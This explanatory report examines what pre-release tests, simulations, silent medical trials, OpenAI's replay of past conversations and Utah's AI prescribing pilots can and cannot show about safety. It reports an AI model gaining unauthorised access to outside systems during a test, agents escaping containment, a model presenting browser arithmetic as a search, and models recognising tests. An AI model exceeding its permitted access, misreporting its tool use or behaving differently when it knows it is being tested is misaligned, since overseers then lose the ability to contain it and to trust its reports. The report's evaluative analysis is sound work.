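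Anthropic had a similar problem with tests built by an outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search for such cases. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. After the first scan, Anthropic could accurately say that it had found three incidents, but not that only three had occurred.

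Testers can support a claim that a test environment is isolated by trying to break out of it themselves, recording all traffic across its boundary, and checking those records independently of the agents. UK AISI released a benchmark in March 2026 that measures whether agents can escape from a common kind of closed environment, and it has changed its own security since the July incident. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sets the standard that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee this, and that researchers expect better security controls alone won't be enough.

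### The evidence on loss of control

These incidents bear on a larger worry that people could lose control of advanced AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists this among the risks developers must assess. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the quality of the evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

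The review covers 19 studies and eight properties that could contribute to such a loss, including strategic deception, self-preservation and a system's ability to copy itself. Three reviewers used the validity framework of Salaudeen and colleagues to rate independently whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered it fully, and would generalise to real use. An insufficient rating on any of these made the study's evidence "speculative". A study that received mostly cautious ratings could support a judgement of "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its result.

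Loss of control was rated weakly plausible overall, as were six of the eight properties. Self-copying was rated speculative because its two studies had conflicting results. Situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. None of the 19 studies was strong on generalising to real use.

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to describe the strength and direction of the evidence. The term is easily misread as "unlikely", but they give no probability. A developer could not cite the review to show that the risk is low, because the rating reflects weak tests more than reassuring results. The review does not show that the risk is high either. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking demonstrations of danger, and even these did not lead to a stronger rating.

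The review also considers only models released up to mid-2025, and its rating for situational awareness fits poorly with a 2026 result in which a model identified fabricated tool responses in 89% of runs. The reviewers used the term to cover more than recognising a simulation, but that ability matters most for testing.

For the most dangerous properties, better evidence than pre-release tests and simulations may never be available. Nobody could responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it copies itself and resists removal. Drug law has an Animal Rule for treatments that would be unethical to test in people, and for these AI risks someone must also decide in advance what weaker evidence to accept. Uuk and colleagues suggest that regulators should adjust their expectations for such risks instead of applying a single standard.

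### Borrowed vocabulary

"Safety case", "assurance" and "threshold" are established terms in industries such as nuclear power and rail, where a safety case usually has to satisfy an independent regulator and can draw on decades of failure data. When an AI company writes, reviews and accepts its own safety case without outside approval, an engineer from one of these industries could fairly object that the term suggests a standard nobody has enforced. The same objection applies to simulators. According to Oefinger and colleagues, the established procedures for approving simulators assume that they can be checked against an independent reality, and nobody had adapted those procedures to simulators that are themselves AI.

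*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the evidence doesn't justify some claims in OpenAI's system card about Astra's alignment and about what Astra cannot do.

People who work on safety cases for AI have generally promised less than the term "safety case" implies. In 2024, UK AISI described its work as "sketching" safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. Its inability template covers only part of a case. The institute presents safety cases as a way for companies to carry out the plans in their safety frameworks. On this view, writing out an incomplete argument is useful because it shows which evidence is missing, while waiting for mature standards would leave developers with thresholds but no stated reasoning for how a model meets them.

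That is a good reason to draft safety cases early, but it doesn't justify citing a draft as proof of safety. A company could answer much of the objection by naming who reviewed its safety case, what power the reviewer had to reject it, and which premises remain untested.

### What developers can claim at this stage

In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose that a deployment claim based on closed test environments can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. This resembles the lowest-component rule for readiness levels, but applies to evidence instead of parts of the system. For example, if a test is highly realistic and covers many scenarios but nobody has checked its isolation, adding scenarios won't strengthen a claim that depends on the agents having been isolated. Singh and colleagues say that a benchmark alone cannot support a claim of deployment safety,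 and that a simulator cannot support a claim about the real world without calibration, a measure of uncertainty and evidence that its results transfer.

After tests and simulations, that rule would allow the wording on the left below, if true, but not the wording on the right.

| Supported at this stage | Not supported at this stage |
|---|---|
| "With these tools and this computing budget, our testers could not get version 4.1 to complete the tasks." | "Version 4.1 cannot do this." |
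| "In 300 simulated runs, the model never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It often wrote that it might be in a test." | "The model does not attack outsiders." |
| "Ten specialists spent two weeks attacking the safeguards and found no way past them." | "The safeguards cannot be bypassed." |
| "We recorded all traffic during the test and found no contact with outside systems." | "The agents were isolated." |

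Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested models in simulated tasks and reported "no confirmed instances" of research sabotage. This wording is a good example to follow because it allows for ambiguous cases and for sabotage that the tests did not provoke.

Tests before release can support stronger claims that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. After a single genuine success at a dangerous task, a developer can state that the model is capable of it under those conditions. Even after a thousand failures, better testers or an easier opportunity might still have produced a success. These tests are therefore better grounds for delaying a release or adding a safeguard than for calling a model safe.

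Tests and simulations before release also provide little evidence of readiness. The testers chose the tasks, so the results don't show which requests real users will send, how often the model will get those wrong, or whether the people relying on it will notice the errors. A developer can begin to learn what real users request, without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes, by running the model on live inputs and withholding its outputs.

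## What shadow deployment can support

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how shadow deployment works at Stanford's hospitals, where the team silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory test results.

1. A doctor clicks to order a test, and the hospital's records system sends the patient's identifier to the model's software.
2. The software collects the patient's current data, and the model makes a prediction.
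3. The software stores the prediction with the time and the data behind it, and shows the doctor nothing.
4. When the true result arrives, another program finds it and attaches it to the prediction.
5. The researchers compare the two across many patients.

The fourth step can take a while. If a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, its predictions can't all be checked until those 30 days have passed.

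A live run can expose faults that a test on stored data misses. Researchers who build a test set from old records may exclude some patients for reasons that emerged only later, such as a cancelled test, but a live model has to make its prediction before those reasons emerge. Corbin and colleagues found that live performance differed from the estimates based on old records. They recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the live figures where possible.

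Some patients never get the test that would show whether a model was right. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that look for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common. Confirming the disease takes an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, and doctors order one only for some patients. A silent trial could run such a model on everyone who has an electrocardiogram but could score it only on those who also had an echocardiogram. The disease is probably rarer in the other patients, so a larger share of the model's warnings about them would be false.

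### The kidney model that flagged every scan

Hydronephrosis is swelling of a kidney that does not drain properly. Some infants recover without treatment and others need surgery, but finding out which can take years of scans and some painful tests. A team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children trained a model to tell these cases apart from ultrasound images. On stored images, its area under the curve was 0.90. It flagged 92% of the obstructed kidneys, defined as those that surgeons eventually operated on, and correctly cleared 69% of the rest.

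From August to December 2020, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) ran the model silently on 523 scans of new patients' kidneys. The clinical team never saw its results and treated the children as usual. Their paper, *The silent trial*, reports that the model flagged every kidney as obstructed and that the area under the curve fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

The researchers suspected three causes and tried correcting for each. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average instead of 61). More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% instead of 36%). The image files had also changed, from processed JPEGs to a mixture of processed and unprocessed PNGs.

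| Version of the model | Tested on | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Stored images | 0.90 |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 |
| With age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 |
| With images re-saved as JPEGs | First silent trial | 0.84 |
| With both changes | First silent trial | 0.85 |
| With both changes, retrained on old and new data | Second silent trial | 0.91 |

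Almost all of the recovery came from re-saving the images. The children's ages and the side of the obstruction had changed too, but correcting for them made little difference. A test on stored images could not have found this fault, because the stored images were all in the old format.

The 0.85 is weaker evidence than the 0.91, because the team found the repair by experimenting on the same scans that produced the 0.85. The second silent trial used 711 scans that the team had not used for the repair. Even in that trial, the model correctly cleared only 54% of the unobstructed kidneys, so about four in five of its warnings were false. Both trials took place at one hospital and treated the surgeons' decisions as the truth. They could therefore support a claim such as "on 711 scans at our hospital, the model flagged 97% of the kidneys that surgeons operated on and 46% of the others". No doctor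 had used the model to decide whether a child needed a test, so the trials could not show that it spares children unnecessary tests.

### What silent trials measure and leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by Adelaide University and published in *Nature Health* in 2026, identified 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria for a silent trial. The great majority of these reported technical measures such as the area under the curve. Far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what clinicians established about the patients, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. Such checks matter because a silent trial can use live data and still rely on a poor definition of the outcome, as Epic did when it counted sepsis from hospital bills. The studies also reported relatively little about how staff would work with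 the tool.

The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials and wide variation in what researchers called them and why they ran them. A hospital told that a product "has completed a silent trial" therefore learns little unless it also knows what the trial measured. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, one of the reviewers, said some trials used measures "that weren't clinically useful". Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the kidney study, leads a project to write guidance and would like silent trials to be mandatory. The guidance would have to come first, because without it a trial that measured almost nothing would meet the requirement.

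Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran a shadow deployment of software that looks for 124 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays and can move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist to read. Each hospital must decide in advance which abnormalities should trigger this, and the shadow deployment was meant to help them choose. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran the software silently on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested in the summer of 2024 and on older X-rays from 1,282 patients known to have lung cancer.

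| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | Routine X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 (the chosen setting) | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The last column comes directly from the shadow run and shows hospitals how many X-rays each setting would send to the front of the queue. Other figures depend on an assumption, because nobody followed up the 13,802 routine patients to see who had cancer. The team assumed that 1% had a cancer visible on the X-ray, and from this estimated that 99.95% of unflagged X-rays were free of lung cancer. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because under the same assumption 99% of all the X-rays were free of it.

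The 95.9% covers only cancers for which a radiologist had already reported an abnormality, and up to 20% of lung cancers can't be seen on an X-ray. The trusts could say that the setting would have prioritised 96% of the cancers their radiologists had noticed, but not that the software finds 96% of lung cancers. Bramley and colleagues chose the 32 abnormalities partly from the same data, so they describe the result as calibration rather than independent validation. The authors included employees of the software's maker and of the company that supplied the platform.

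The trusts used the results to prepare the clinical safety case they need before switching the software on. The shadow run supports the part of that case about which X-rays would move forward. But moving a fifth of the X-rays forward makes the others wait longer, and the shadow run could not test how the longer wait affects patients because it left the queue unchanged. Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that this effect needs further study.

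### When nobody acts on the output

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should judge medical AI by its effect on patients, which a silent trial can't measure. For example, an accurate warning doesn't help a patient whose doctor had already noticed the problem.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, the silent phase covers issues such as missing data, delays, performance in different patient groups, and how often the model is applied to patients it was not built for. Later studies, in which clinicians see the output, cover excessive trust, overruled advice and disruption to the clinic.

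Hiding the output can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a silent model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, but a nurse notices the same signs and prevents it. The record then shows a false alarm. This will happen more often when staff are better at preventing the outcome.

Researchers can sometimes use off-policy evaluation to estimate the effects of actions that weren't taken from records of past decisions. Suppose a model recommends admitting a certain type of patient, and doctors have admitted one in ten of them. Researchers can count each admitted patient ten times to estimate what would have happened had doctors admitted them all. This works only if the records contain the reasons for the doctors' choices. If doctors admitted the patients who looked most ill but didn't record how ill they looked, the estimate will make admission seem more dangerous than it is. If doctors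 never admitted such patients, the records contain no outcomes from which to estimate the effect of admission.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI uses a variant of shadow deployment that draws its inputs from recent conversations. Its researchers published an early version in December 2025 and a fuller study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.), in June 2026. The researchers take a real conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers use the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release, and can later check the forecast against real use.

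The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that previously provoked misbehaviour. For prohibited content, the only category those tests cover, replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 20 of 27 cases, against 16 for the existing tests. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the existing tests in 7 (54%). Replay looks better in the second comparison, but a developer cannot know before release which rates will change that much.

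Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does sums in a web browser but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and say they have since fixed the difference they think mattered most.

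For GPT-5.4, replay did about as well as a simpler forecast that assumed every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers had predicted that replay would do better, but on their main statistical score it did not. Replay did beat the existing tests, but less convincingly than the study's title suggests. The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, and these showed no clear advantage over those tests. It then improved its software and registered new forecasts after the release, before anybody on the team had looked at the outcomes. These later forecasts did show an advantage, which shrank when the team corrected an error in the comparison.

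Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than conventional evaluations are. Asked which records came from evaluations, GPT-5.2 picked out at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. A model's good behaviour in replay is therefore less likely to be due to it recognising a test.

The forecasts apply only to the conversations that OpenAI replayed, which left out business customers, coding agents, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure misbehaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A very rare catastrophe would probably not appear in the replay, so OpenAI presents replay as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

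### Agents and the first divergent action

The kidney model makes one prediction per scan, and its prediction doesn't change the next scan. In replay, the system also gives only one reply. In both cases the recorded inputs stay valid however the system responds, so shadow methods work well for single steps.

An agent's actions change what it sees next. Suppose a clinic runs an assistant in shadow, and a patient writes that she has run out of tablets. The assistant decides to ask her which dose she takes, while the real receptionist books her an appointment. The patient never sees the assistant's question, so she doesn't answer it, and her next message is about the appointment. From then on, the record describes events that would not have happened if the assistant had been in charge. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that control networks, also points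 out that a different plan leads to different responses from the environment, and that estimating those responses requires a simulation.

Even an agent that usually agrees with the staff will soon depart from their recorded actions. If it has a 95% chance of matching the recorded action at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of matching all of the first 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. For 200 steps, the chance is below 1 in 20,000. An operator can return the agent to the recorded path after every step and score only its next action. That would support a claim about how often it chooses a suitable next action, but not about how often it completes a task safely, because returning it to the path prevents early mistakes from causing later ones.

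OpenAI's researchers wanted to replay the work of coding agents, which can involve hundreds of actions, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to forecast. They instead had a second model simulate the systems' responses, using about 120,000 records of work by agents for OpenAI's own staff. To help it, they provided the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of network services. They then tested whether a third model could tell real records from simulated ones. The third model mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources. With all of them, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

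That result shows that the invented responses are plausible, but they can still be wrong. For example, a simulated server might accept a command that the real one would have rejected. Williams and colleagues also note that the original record helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path, which is where a forecast would be most useful. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own work through GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, but a model is less likely to diverge from a record of its own work.

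OpenAI later ran a simulation of this kind for GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many of the more serious misconduct flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was much larger in the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, where Astra's rate fell to zero, although the two measure different kinds of misconduct. A customer deciding how much ordinary work to delegate would learn more from the simulation.

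### Consent, privacy and withheld warnings

Shadow deployment spares people the system's mistakes but still uses their data, often without asking them. The Manchester trusts anonymised the X-ray data and ran the project as a service evaluation, which did not require formal ethical approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that in the US, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but the reviewers must decide whether the software counts as a medical device. In Toronto, 68% of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor.

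OpenAI replays only the conversations of users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removes identifying details automatically. This protects people who object, but it also means nobody has tested the forecasts on their conversations, which may be more sensitive than average. Outsiders can't check the results on the same data because the conversations are private.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use WildChat as a substitute for a company's private data. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose participants got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Forecasts made by replaying about 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. For six kinds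 of misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as misstating what the model has completed, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to check a claim about ordinary chat, but would need newer data, with people's consent, to check a claim about agents.

A silent trial withholds a system's correct outputs as well as its incorrect ones. Bramley and colleagues note that some of the X-rays they counted as false alarms may have come from patients with undiagnosed cancer. Those patients were no worse off than under ordinary care, but the software may have detected something that nobody told them about. A hospital could decide in advance that a doctor will review the most alarming outputs while there is still time to help. The trial would then no longer be silent for those patients, because the output would affect their care.

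## What bounded pilots can support

In a bounded pilot, people act on the system's output, so the results can support claims about consequences as well as accuracy. They can support those claims only for the people, places and level of supervision in the pilot.

### The parts of a pilot

Suppose a clinic wants its AI assistant to advise patients on non-prescription medicines. The clinic might begin with 300 adults at one branch for three months, and let the assistant recommend a medicine but not order one. These limits reduce the harm a fault could do, and the clinic should state them in any claim it bases on the results. Success with adults at one branch is little evidence of how the assistant would perform with children or at a branch where most patients speak another language.

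The limit on authority is easy to overlook because the software may be identical whether it recommends an action or takes it. An assistant that recommends a medicine could make the same mistake as often as one that orders it, but a pharmacist has a chance to catch the mistake only when the assistant is recommending.

If 4 of the 300 patients report side effects, the clinic can't tell whether that is good or bad without a comparison group, such as similar patients who asked a pharmacist instead. It should also write down beforehand which outcomes it will count. Otherwise it could measure ten things and report only the two that improved.

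A stop rule might pause the pilot after any hospital admission linked to the assistant's advice. Setting the rule in advance matters because people who have put months into a project can usually find a reason not to count a particular incident. The clinic also needs an expansion gate, which specifies the results it must see before relaxing a limit. Without one, a pilot tends to grow as long as nobody has noticed a problem.

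### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules so that a company can test an AI product. State and federal law don't normally let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah's first prescribing pilot uses software from Doctronic to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew a controlled substance.

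Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, physicians review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

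The agreement requires Doctronic to measure, among other things, how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate that the company must reach before physicians stop checking renewals in advance. It also sets no numerical threshold for stopping the pilot. The state or the company may end the pilot at any time for any reason, so someone would have to decide after each incident whether it was serious enough to justify that.

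The gate's effect also depends on whether it counts prescriptions or patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors were checking the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, whereas the signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients. The list of medications includes apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding. Under the signed wording, apixaban could pass the gate after only a few checks if most of the 250 patients take statins or blood pressure tablets.

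To show that its AI was ready for the pilot, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the pilot's first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that a physician would not. The urgent-care study was a poor guide to how the AI would handle renewals, but the two agreement rates measure different tasks, so they don't show that the AI got worse.

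After about three months, the state reported in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents, and that the disagreements Doctronic had analysed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". It also reported that an outside team had found potential weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

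These results come from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed, and the state has since begun an independent review. They all come from the phase in which a clinician authorised every renewal. The results support the claim that physicians usually agreed with Doctronic's AI, but not the claim that the AI renews prescriptions safely by itself.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board objected to the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also complained that the state had not consulted it, and wanted the pilot "immediately suspended" (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*). The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP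 Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety in phase one before phase two began.

The pilot's main measures could easily miss the harm that the board described. They cover agreement with physicians, completed transactions, satisfaction and speed, none of which would show that a patient needed a different drug a year later. Doctronic argues that clinicians already renew many prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the AI's questions about side effects and new conditions might be an improvement. A comparison with ordinary renewals could test both the board's argument and Doctronic's, but the agreement doesn't require one.

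### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, gives an AI more authority over a less dangerous set of drugs. The AI can issue first prescriptions, but only to adults and only for preapproved acne treatments applied to the skin. It can't treat severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

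For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them daily up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, which could mean that sampling begins after 600.

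Nolla already claims that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. To judge this claim, a reader would need to know how many cases there were and whether the clinicians saw the AI's answer before forming their own. The order matters because people tend to accept a plausible suggestion they have already seen.

The pilot should allow Nolla to make more specific statements at each gate. The figures in this table are invented.

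| When | What Nolla could state, if true | What it still could not state |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 patients | "Physicians checked every prescription before we issued it, and changed 3 of the first 100." | "Our AI prescribes safely without a doctor." |
| After 500 patients | "Our AI issued prescriptions to 400 adults before a physician saw them. Physicians reviewed them all within a day and would have changed 9." | "Our AI is as safe as a visit to a dermatologist." |
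| After one year | "Physicians checked a random sample of 600 later prescriptions and would have changed 2%." | "Only 2% of patients had a problem." |

The last statement on the right fails because a physician's review measures only whether the prescription was reasonable. A patient whose skin becomes sore may stop using the cream and tell nobody. To learn how patients fared, Nolla would have to contact them, including those who had cancelled. To support the comparison with a dermatologist, Nolla would also need a group of similar patients who saw one. Even then, 500 patients are too few to rule out a rare reaction.

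The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that Utah is not endorsing or approving Nolla's use of AI, and bars the company from implying otherwise in its advertising. Nolla could say "Utah has authorised our pilot", because the agreement allows factual statements, but "Utah-approved AI" would probably break the rule. Doctronic's stricter agreement requires the company to get written permission before mentioning the agreement in advertising at all.

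### What the Thai clinics showed

A supervising physician can catch a bad prescription, but not problems that never appear in the system's output. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease, for example, had matched specialists on stored images, but when Google researchers studied it in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019, it rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images (21%) because their quality was too low.

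Refusing a blurred image is a sensible precaution in a laboratory, but in these clinics it meant telling a patient to see a specialist elsewhere, which could involve a day of travel and lost wages. Nurses sometimes had to refer patients whose eyes they thought were healthy. Some nurses began discouraging patients from joining the study because they feared sending them on a needless journey.

A silent trial could have shown how many images were rejected and how long uploads took on the clinic's internet connection. It could not have shown that nurses would steer patients away, because nobody would have been following the software's instructions. It would have been correct throughout to claim that the software was accurate, but not that it was ready for rural clinics.

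The accuracy claim later held up in the field. In a 2022 study of more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai sites, the software caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists caught 85%. The early difficulties therefore justified changing how clinics used the software, but were weak grounds for abandoning it.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California has turned stages like these into law. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, in which the public can use the cars. A company that wants to charge for rides also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Each permit depends on declared conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, so it is much more informative than a name like "Full Self-Driving".

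Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received its deployment permit in 2021. At first, it could operate only in parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. In August 2023, the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

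On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is usually the safe choice, but the software failed to recognise that she was underneath. A safety driver might well have kept the car still, so years of testing with safety drivers might never have exposed this fault.

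The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the company initially showed officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to a federal investigation of the crash. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so in effect the DMV moved it back to the earliest stage.

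A stage-based system needs this kind of demotion, but the DMV had no fixed number of crashes at which it had to act. It also depended on the company for much of its evidence. An operator that wants to keep its permit has a reason to hide the incidents that should trigger a stop rule.

Testing and deployment still required separate permits in 2026. Since July of that year, a state law has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives the DMV evidence that doesn't come from the companies. In 2025, the DMV proposed requiring a minimum number of test miles before a company moves up a stage. Like Utah's patient counts, a mileage requirement ensures some evidence without specifying how good it must be.

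### When a pilot needs random assignment

Most pilots can support a claim about what happened, such as "the AI issued 400 prescriptions and physicians would have changed 9". Claims that a system "reduces", "improves" or "prevents" something are causal, so they need evidence of what would have happened without it. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* makes this distinction for hospitals. Tracking deaths after a hospital installs a warning system can show whether an early improvement seems to last, but better staffing or a mild winter could produce the same trend.

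In surgery, AI has reached live operations without that evidence. Surgeons removing a gallbladder sometimes cut the wrong duct, and several groups have built AI that labels the anatomy on the surgeon's screen. In *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) examined 39 reports on such systems in detail. Six showed that the software could run during live operations, and one followed it after deployment, but none showed fewer bile duct injuries. Major injuries occur in only about 2 to 4 of every 1,000 operations, so a pilot in one operating theatre can show that the software keeps up with the video but can provide little evidence about whether it prevents harm.

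In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups should differ only by luck in other respects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people. They follow from five principles:

- The outcome must measure the ability or benefit that the claim is about. If AI makes essays longer and more fluent, a score that rewards length and fluency may rise without any improvement in reasoning.
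- The difference between groups must be due to the AI. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, colleagues may share its answers, and a supplier may update the model halfway through. Researchers should therefore monitor who uses what, fix the model version, and randomise whole teams where members influence one another.
- Researchers must specify the people, tasks, setting and system to which the result applies.
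- The statistics must be strong enough. For a new causal claim, the guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 in place of the usual 0.05. If 1,000 useless products each went through a trial, about 5 would pass by luck instead of 50.
- Others must be able to check the work, which requires details such as the model version, prompts and settings.

A stricter threshold requires a larger trial. Fixing the model version is also a problem because, as *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out, a trial typically takes at least a year, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The review favours trials that can adapt as results arrive, with continuous monitoring between trials.

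Updating can also damage a model that works. Suppose a sepsis warning leads doctors to treat high-risk patients earlier, and more of them survive. A model retrained on those records may learn that such patients are at low risk. Accuracy in the first pilot therefore doesn't guarantee that the retrained version will be accurate.

### Easy sites, hidden errors and permanent pilots

Companies usually run pilots where somebody has volunteered, which favours places with good equipment and enthusiastic staff. The same review cites research in which a model that predicts how patients with schizophrenia respond to treatment did well in one setting but was close to random in another. Naming the site in the claim makes it accurate, but doesn't help a buyer whose clinic is different. A second pilot at a site chosen because it is difficult would be more useful than a larger one at the first site.

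Supervision is harder to deal with, because physicians who quietly correct the AI's errors can make it appear safer than it is, as attentive drivers can with Tesla's software. Nolla could avoid this in its first stage by recording every correction, since each one shows what the AI would have prescribed alone. That works only if the physicians review carefully, because a tired reviewer who approves everything would make the AI's record look perfect.

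A draft law that Utah posted on 24 November 2026 defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). By that definition, Nolla's patients would have meaningful review only in the first stage. A daily check can still detect a mistake, but it may do so after the patient has received the cream.

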